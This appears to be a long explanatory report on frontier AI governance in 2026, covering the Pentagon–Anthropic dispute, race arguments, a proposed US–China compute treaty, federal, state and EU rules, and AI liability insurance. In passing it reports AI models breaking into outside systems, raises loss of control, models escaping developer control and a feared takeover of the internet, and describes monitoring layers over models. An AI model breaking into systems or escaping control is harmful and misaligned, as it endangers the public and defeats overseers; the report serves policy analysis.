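The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows how military competition can make a government resist a supplier's safety limits. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In later negotiations over the use of its Claude models, the company asked to exclude two uses, "mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons" (*Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

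The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operated without human involvement. He said the department would end the partnership and declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if the company did not agree by the evening of Friday, 27 February 2026, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. Anthropic refused. That Friday, Hegseth ordered the designation, and Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems.

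If the department did not want to do either of the things Anthropic wanted to rule out, the dispute was mainly about who should decide. The department had a reasonable case that an elected government, not a private supplier, should determine how the armed forces use lawful tools. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belonged to the military, but saw its two exceptions as limits on broad categories of use. A government can change its own policy or how it interprets the law without asking anyone, while changing a contract would have required Anthropic's consent.

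The department relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. This ruling supports restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering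 further review.

Anthropic's rivals had opened their AI to military use before the dispute began. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, OpenAI changed its usage policy in 2024 to allow military use, and Meta offered its Llama models to the US government for national security later that year. In February 2025, Google dropped a long-standing ban on using its AI for weapons, despite employee protests. The department could therefore threaten to replace Anthropic, and a supplier that insisted on limits risked losing business to companies that had relaxed theirs.

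The November understanding with China resembles one of the exceptions Anthropic had requested, because both would keep humans involved in the use of force. But Bessent's version applies to major military operations and might allow a small drone to choose its own target. It is also a commitment between governments, so suppliers have no say.

### Whether there is a race to win

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the idea of an AI race is mistaken. The space race ended when astronauts landed on the Moon, but military AI has no such endpoint, because each side will keep adding capabilities. In their view, a country could "win" permanently only by using a temporary advantage to conquer or disable its rival, which would itself be a catastrophe.

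But a temporary lead can matter if a war happens while it lasts. AI that improves itself might also turn a short lead into a long one. Arbel and Tokson doubted this in May 2026 because they expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and thought competitors would soon have self-improving systems too. The acceleration that Amodei described in September has strengthened the case for taking the possibility seriously, because if progress doubles in speed, a six-month lead represents twice as large a gap in capability.

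Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI knowledge spreads too quickly for anyone to keep a lead. Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake them. Racing ahead can also speed up a rival's progress, because competitors can learn from a release that an approach works even if the methods stay secret. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, without revealing its methods. DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

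Some leads do last, as Arbel and Tokson acknowledge. A few countries have kept their advantage for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because both depend on factories and practical experience that are hard to copy. The US lead in AI depends partly on such chips. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making them, and chip controls aim to preserve that advantage.

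If knowledge leaks quickly, the US gives up less by slowing down, because it would soon lose its lead anyway. But it also cannot plan to race ahead now and use its lead to work on safety later. That plan is more realistic if the lead depends on chips.

An AI race can also endanger the countries in it. Arbel and Tokson describe building superintelligence before anyone can align it as "collective suicide with extra steps". They also worry that commanders under pressure will hand decisions to AI because it is faster. Both sides in the war in Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

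The usual objection to slowing down alone is that a country would give up its lead and remove only part of the danger, as a company would by dropping out of the race. This is a good argument against a long unilateral halt, but it also gives both countries a reason to slow down together. It does not justify skipping precautions that take little time.

Much of the disagreement is about how bad it would be for the other country to win. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes the fewest precautions when it considers a rival's success as bad as an AI disaster. Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter is close to that view. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be harmful but survivable, and that uncontrolled AI would not be survivable, should be willing to give up more of the US lead for safety.

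Companies also benefit from the idea of a race. According to the AI Now Institute, industry-backed groups have used it since the mid-2010s to oppose regulation, including a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms. Their interest in the argument is a reason to examine it carefully, but doesn't make it wrong. Politicians in both main US parties have voiced the same fear.

### A treaty and how to check it

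Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement under which the US and China would together stop developing more capable AI, though people could keep using existing systems. Its purpose is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until they can do so safely, which might take decades. The two countries would sit on an executive council that could later admit others, and they would press the rest of the world to join.

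The draft limits the number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), that a developer may use to train a model:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict enough to rule out training DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to check, because better methods let developers train a more capable model with the same computing power.

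Since neither government would trust the other's word, the agreement relies on controlling AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. Verification would have three parts:

1. Governments would find existing chips by tracing sales, requiring owners to report them, monitoring electricity use, gathering intelligence, inspecting suspicious sites and listening to whistleblowers.
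2. They would track new chips from the factory, so that nobody could divert them to a secret site.
3. Inspectors would monitor how data centres used their chips, starting with whether they were running existing models or training new ones.

Scher and colleagues consider this practical because frontier AI development needs thousands of chips. But their limits are well below the frontier. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a thousand chips would reach the prohibited level in less than 12 days, and a hundred in about four months. A hundred chips are much easier to hide than a large data centre, so inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip, including those in military facilities. A higher limit would be easier to enforce but would allow more dangerous models.

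The ban on research would be even harder to verify, because a researcher can develop a better training method with few chips. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers, who may be less willing to speak in a country that punishes them severely. If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions or restrict its chip supply. As a last resort, they could disrupt its AI development, but sabotaging a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a war.

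Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. It would also mean giving up the US lead and some of AI's benefits, and inspections might leak sensitive information. They suggest building up to the full agreement in stages. The two governments could use the same methods to check compliance with a milder agreement, for example one whose limit on training starts higher and rises each year. Each country would then give up less by complying and lose less if it misjudged the other.

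Other countries would eventually have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US and China stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

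## What governments have required and what they have left to others

A government can regulate the AI companies on its own territory without a treaty, but governments compete for investment much as companies compete for customers. The American rules in force in December 2026 mostly require frontier developers to describe their safety work, without specifying how safe a model must be.

### Why rivalry weakens domestic rules

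A company that dislikes a rule can threaten to leave. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. Such a threat can work even if the company would probably stay. In an invented example, a developer brings a state 10 units of wages and taxes, and a strict safety rule would prevent 30 units of expected harm, only 1.5 of them inside the state. If officials see a 20% chance that the rule will drive the company out, they expect the state to lose 2 units of income and avoid at most 1.5 units of harm. They therefore drop the rule, and people elsewhere bear most of the danger.

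A company cannot always escape regulation by moving. The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so a company can avoid it only by giving up European customers. Companies lose more by leaving a large market than a small one, so the government of a large market can set stricter rules.

Timing also gives governments a reason to keep rules weak. A new data centre brings construction jobs and tax revenue within a year or two, while the accident a rule might prevent could happen under a later government or not at all.

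Officials also depend on the companies for expertise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft federal testing scheme before the White House finished it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. In October 2026, the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before the House of Representatives and thought it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Officials have good reason to consult the people who know the models best, but a company that writes the first draft of a bill also sets the starting point for negotiations.

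### The June 2026 order and the export controls

In January 2025, President Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced AI. His administration believed that a hands-off policy would best help the country beat China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration's attitude shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company before release. CAISI already had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

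Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a wider scheme:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". The tests and the threshold are secret.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
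4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the scheme. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside it. The order rules out using the scheme to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under the order, only the developer could stop the release if officials found something alarming during their 30 days. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, criticised the lack of clear guidance on what would happen to the threats officials identified (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*).

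The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There is a case for hiding the threshold, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, but that doesn't explain why the confidentiality terms and the procedure are also hidden. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether the scheme is adequate or whether a company has followed it.

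The government has a way to stop a model, and it used it ten days after the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied national security export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and those it employed (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. The government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security and withdrew the controls on 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

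These controls bind companies, and having seen them used, companies probably feel less free to refuse the voluntary scheme. In July, OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model. But export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, and a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous regardless of who was using it. The directive on Fable and Mythos still let Anthropic's American staff use the models in-house.

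### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Musk signed for his own company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

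1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on what they find.

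Under the Accord, only the company can stop a release. The board committee could presumably press managers to hold a model back, but the auditor can only report. Government officials have no part in the decision. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. It creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies already had several of the practices in place, so signing it required less change than the four layers suggest.

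Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

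*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the task force and the six companies agreed on in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene its board committee. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have standards to audit against. The companies write those standards themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

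### State laws and the EU's AI Act

US states and the EU have passed binding laws. The laws differ, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

| Law | Main duties | Outside audit | Largest fine | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents to the state | Not required | $1 million per violation | No |
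| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents | Not routine, but the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, the Commission can make a company restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

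Amodei also counts Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in early 2026, as transparency legislation.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and can be fined for breaking it, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from in-house use of its models. But the company decides what to promise, and it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its safety policy, which SB 53 would not have prevented, shows how much a rewrite can remove.

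The fines differ even more than the duties. California's maximum is $1 million, a tiny fraction of the $30 billion that OpenAI was trying to raise in September. The EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion for a company with annual sales of $50 billion. A developer might treat California's fine as a minor expense, but not the EU's.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were also due to start that month, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards were late. These duties include risk management and human oversight. Most developers may check their own compliance, though some products need an outside assessor. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the start date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already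 have their own safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 has consequences for AI governance elsewhere. That influence depends on Congress leaving state laws alone, which looked doubtful for much of 2026.

### The bills before Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet, but thought it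 would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. On 23 July, the two representatives introduced the draft's core provisions on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

By December, Congress had three main proposals, none of them law. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Beyer, his fellow Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

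| | Who tests the models | What a model must satisfy | Limit on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release | None |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, before in-house use as well as release | CAISI could require one |

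The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because it covers development. CAISI could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit the resources companies put into new models, or require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties for violations.

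The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, its main protections would not begin until July 2028, well after the 6 to 12 months within which Amodei feared a takeover of the internet. Trump could also veto the act, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

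The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to test models before release would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry of assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided Congress pays for enough staff. With too few, either the tests would become superficial or every release would wait in a queue.

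### Amodei's five principles

In November, Amodei proposed five elements for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development. Of the three proposals in Congress, only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the last two.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants to keep existing liability law, which lets people sue a company whose carelessness harms them, and says complying with AI regulation should not by itself protect a company from a lawsuit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned.

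These principles go much further than the draft bill that had leaked a month earlier. They are closer to Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which took aviation as its model. The essay proposed mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Under its proposal, the government could then block or reverse a release. The text that Anthropic's lobbyists support once Congress starts amending the bills will be a better guide to the company's position.

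### The case for light rules

Amodei has explained that he favoured light rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody then knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He thought a detailed law might impose useless paperwork and miss the real risks. Disclosure seemed to him a better first step, because what companies revealed could help legislators write more precise laws later.

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, but by the time they are clear, the technology may be hard to control. If AI is speeding up its own development, each year of waiting to regulate does more harm than the last. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports independent verification, shares the worry that fixed rules go out of date, but proposes a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable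 for real-world results (Capitol Releases).

Rules can also slow useful products and protect large companies from new rivals. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 20% for one with $50 million. Exempting small companies solves most of this problem, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But as training becomes cheaper, a company below that threshold might build a dangerous model.

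Political abuse is harder to guard against. A federal judge has already found that the government retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic, and an administration that could block any model would have a stronger means of punishing a company it disliked. Amodei proposes confining the power to the four dangers and adding protections against favouritism. Published criteria and quick appeals to a court would also help, though a company that won its appeal after three months might already have lost its lead.

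### What is still missing

In the EU, the Commission can demand information, enforce common duties, impose large fines and withdraw a model from the market. It has much less hold over a model that an American company uses only in-house at home. In early December 2026, federal law and California's SB 53 together still lacked:

1. Information: a legal right for outsiders to examine a frontier model during training or before release. Federal testers see what developers agree to show them, and California relies on the companies' own accounts.
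2. A common rule: a shared limit on how much risk is acceptable. Each company writes its own safety framework, and under the Accord its own internal standards.
3. A penalty: a fine large enough to outweigh the gain from releasing a model early. Breaking the Accord or ignoring the June scheme carries no fine at all.
4. The power to stop: clear authority for an official to halt training, in-house use or release because a model is unsafe. Export controls can block foreign access, but they were not designed for this purpose.

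## Whether insurers can make AI companies more careful

An insurer could provide some version of every power that American law still lacks, and it has a financial reason to examine its clients closely. But in 2026, many insurers sought permission to stop covering AI.

### From lawsuits to premiums

Companies buy this kind of cover because they fear liability, a legal duty to pay for harm they cause. Negligence, the usual rule in the US, requires a victim to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company must pay for certain kinds of harm even if it was careful. A developer that nobody can successfully sue has little reason to insure itself against lawsuits.

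An insurer estimates how likely a claim is and how large it could be, then decides whether to offer cover and on what terms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects examples of the tools insurers use. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI systems, but the company did not fund the research.

| Tool | Example |
|---|---|
| Charge according to risk | Nuclear insurers adjust a plant's premium after their engineers rate it |
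| Inspect or monitor | Some car insurers track how their customers drive |
| Set conditions | Cyber insurers require staff to prove their identity in more than one way when they log in |
| Leave part of each loss with the client | A driver pays the first few hundred dollars of a repair |
| Exclude certain losses | Most business policies exclude acts of war |
| Refuse cover | Many insurers stopped offering affordable terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001 |

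Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps any of the premium it does not pay out in claims, so it gains if the client becomes safer. The legal research group LawAI points out that lower risk also lets an insurer cut its prices and attract more customers.

But insurance can make clients less careful, because someone else will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. A second problem, adverse selection, arises when the riskiest companies buy the most cover. Suppose five careful companies each have a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and five careless ones a 5% chance. Fair premiums would be $10 million and $50 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge all ten the average, $30 million. The careful companies think this is too expensive and leave, so the insurer has to raise its price to $50 million for the careless ones that remain.

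Both problems shrink if the insurer can see how careful each client is, but with AI it usually can't. CSIS's 2026 paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls this the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. It cites a 2025 survey in the Lloyd's of London market, in which insurers described themselves as "remote to insureds' use of AI". Fathom sponsored the CSIS paper and would benefit if insurers wanted more independent verification, but the survey came from the insurance market.

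### How much cover would change a developer's choice

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it could owe. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. Suppose it could halve that chance by spending $200 million a year on safety.

Halving the risk would prevent an expected loss of 0.5% × $100 billion, or $500 million, which is well above the $200 million cost of the precaution. But the developer can lose only $10 billion, so the precaution would save it an expected 0.5% × $10 billion, or $50 million, and it does not spend the $200 million.

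Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry insurance, and the insurer sets a fair premium based on the care it observes. If the developer takes the precaution, its premium falls by 0.5% of the amount of cover, and it still saves $50 million on its own assets. With cover of C, it takes the precaution only if

0.5% × (C + $10 billion) ≥ $200 million, which means C ≥ $30 billion.

The same formula gives the most that the developer would spend to halve the risk:

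| Compulsory cover | Most the developer would spend per year |
|---|---|
| None | $50 million |
| $2 billion | $60 million |
| $20 billion | $150 million |
| $30 billion | $200 million |
| $90 billion | $500 million |

These amounts depend on the insurer noticing the precaution. If it notices only half the improvement, the developer needs $60 billion of cover before spending $200 million is worthwhile. If the premium doesn't respond to care at all, a developer with $30 billion of cover stands to gain $50 million from the precaution, the same as without insurance. With cover for the full $100 billion at a fixed premium, it would gain nothing from being careful.

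Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of ordinary commercial insurance, even by combining several policies. That is too little to change the choice in this example. That much coverage would still make many cheaper precautions worthwhile, and an insurer with $20 billion at risk might insist on an expensive one because the loss would bankrupt it.

Today's leading developers are worth far more than $10 billion. When Trout wrote in late 2025, a $20 billion bill might have bankrupted several AI start-ups. OpenAI has since sought investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it could probably raise $20 billion. But most of an AI company's value comes from profits investors expect in the future, and those expectations could disappear after a catastrophe.

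Trout doubts that the industry's main problem is being judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages it might owe, and asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Trout thinks insurers could do more good by correcting overconfidence and paying for safety research that competing developers neglect. This is plausible, but it depends on the insurer's judgment and expertise, which are harder to predict than how it responds to a price.

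### Boilers, reactors and computer networks

Steam boilers are the classic example of insurers making a technology safer. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. Boilers suited this approach because they were similar to one another, their faults were often visible, and explosions were common enough for the company to learn what caused them. One explosion also did not set off others across the country. Better materials and legal safety codes later also helped make boilers safer.

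Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI, because accidents are rare but potentially enormous. Private insurers would not cover the first commercial plants on terms that operators could afford. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped operators' liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). Today each operator carries its own insurance, and if that isn't enough, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants regularly and bases premiums partly on their findings.

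This arrangement gives the insurer good information and every operator a reason to worry about the others. But the cap also means operators do not pay for damage above it in a very large accident. If the developer in the worked example owed no more than $5 billion, it would gain only $25 million by halving its risk, half as much as with no cap and no insurance. Nuclear plants also have a federal regulator that can shut them down, so their safety record does not show how well insurers would do alone.

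*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, presents today's cyber insurance market as a model for AI. Cyber policies from the late 1990s covered little, and standard business policies gradually excluded digital losses. A separate market grew over about two decades, as insurers learned from large data breaches what attacks cost. Applicants fill in long questionnaires about their security, and those with better safeguards pay less.

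Insurers have also priced cyberattacks fairly well. Trout reports that in 2017 they paid out only 32.4% of their cyber premiums in claims, even though the NotPetya attack alone cost them about $3 billion. But an insurer can make a profit without making anyone safer. In a 2025 study of this market, the academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers competed on price and generous cover, checked security superficially, and arguably helped fund criminals by repaying clients' ransoms. Some insurers also hired lawyers who kept damaging findings about breaches secret, which reduced what clients owed but made it harder for others to learn from the attacks.

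The quality of inspection seems to explain much of the difference. Boiler inspectors and nuclear engineers can examine the boiler or reactor itself, while many cyber insurers relied on what clients told them. An AI insurer that relied only on a questionnaire would probably get much the same results as cyber insurers did.

### Are insurers good regulators?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers often do a regulator's work, because they also have to assess harm and decide which precautions are worth taking. They cite insurers that enforce private safety codes, audit clients and pay for research. American car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the federal government did, and later lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

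Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers sometimes make their clients more careful, but think supporters of the idea exaggerate. They describe insurers that underprice risk to win customers, fail to work together, and encourage clients to comply superficially or hide information. Competition also discourages insurers from investing in safety. If one insurer spends $5 million making a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium the next year without having spent anything.

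Studies that Trout reviews suggest that insurers reduce risk in some settings but not in others. American drivers who let insurers monitor them for a possible discount became 30% safer, although they had been safer than average to begin with. Insurers that cover company directors often do little to prevent misconduct. Pollution insurance seems to reduce rare, very large spills, such as major oil spills, but it seems to do little good, or even some harm, where spills are small and frequent.

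This pattern gives some support to insuring frontier developers against catastrophes. These developers are few and large, so an insurer can afford to study each one closely, and even Abraham and Schwarcz think that specialist insurers can be effective. But insurers have decades of experience with oil tankers and none with an AI catastrophe. Car insurers could measure whether airbags saved lives, while an AI insurer might never see enough accidents to learn which precautions work.

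The liability rule also affects what insurers do. Under negligence, courts often judge a company's care against normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers every AI developer might therefore prefer modest standards, since higher ones would make more of its clients negligent. Strict liability removes this incentive, because the insurer pays whether or not its client met the standard. It also gives insurers less opportunity to save money by fighting claims in court instead of preventing accidents.

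### Exclusions and new policies in 2026

Many American insurers base their policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, they have been able to add any of three ISO exclusions to general liability policies, which cover businesses against common claims by outsiders. Insurance Journal sets out what each one removes when generative AI causes the harm:

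| Exclusion | Losses it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers products and completed work |

More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, most of them based on these three, according to CSIS. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of the filings. But an approved filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG, for instance, had no current plans to use its own. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard wording, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting it.

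Some insurers have written much broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI. In July, Verisk confirmed it was working on new exclusions for AI agents.

Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients had not checked whether they were still covered. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that many companies had lost cover without knowing it. Her company sells risk evidence to insurers, so it benefits from such worries. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey consider the concern exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect a separate AI market to develop and point out that insurers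 have already paid some AI claims under existing policies.

When insurers exclude AI errors from cover, a business has to pay for its own mistakes, which can make it more careful. A hospital without this cover might test a diagnostic tool for longer or decide against using it. But an exclusion doesn't help the hospital judge which tool is safe, and if a small business cannot pay for the harm it causes, its victims go uncompensated. Exclusions also slow the deployment of AI much more directly than its development, because they mostly affect businesses that use AI rather than the few that build the best models.

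A few insurers now examine an AI system before covering it. Munich Re insures the accuracy of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. AIUC requires clients to pass quarterly outside tests against AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents, and covers up to $50 million. Armilla, another specialist, covers up to $25 million for errors such as false statements by a chatbot. Harbor, a start-up, plans to monitor its clients' AI agents, block bad decisions before they take effect, and insure the remaining risk. It raised $10 million in October, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

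Harbor's plan would let an insurer stop individual actions by an AI agent, but not stop a developer from training or releasing the model behind it. The new policies also have low limits. AIUC's maximum would cover a loss like the $25 million that criminals stole from the engineering firm Arup by imitating its executives with AI, but it would cover little of a disaster that cost billions.

### What frontier developers can insure

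In October 2025, OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, CSIS reports. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle one copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount. In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

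Ordinary policies probably cover most small accidents that AI developers cause, unless the new exclusions change that. Trout is almost certain that ordinary policies exclude losses from warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. An AI system that shut down a power grid could therefore cause uninsured losses.

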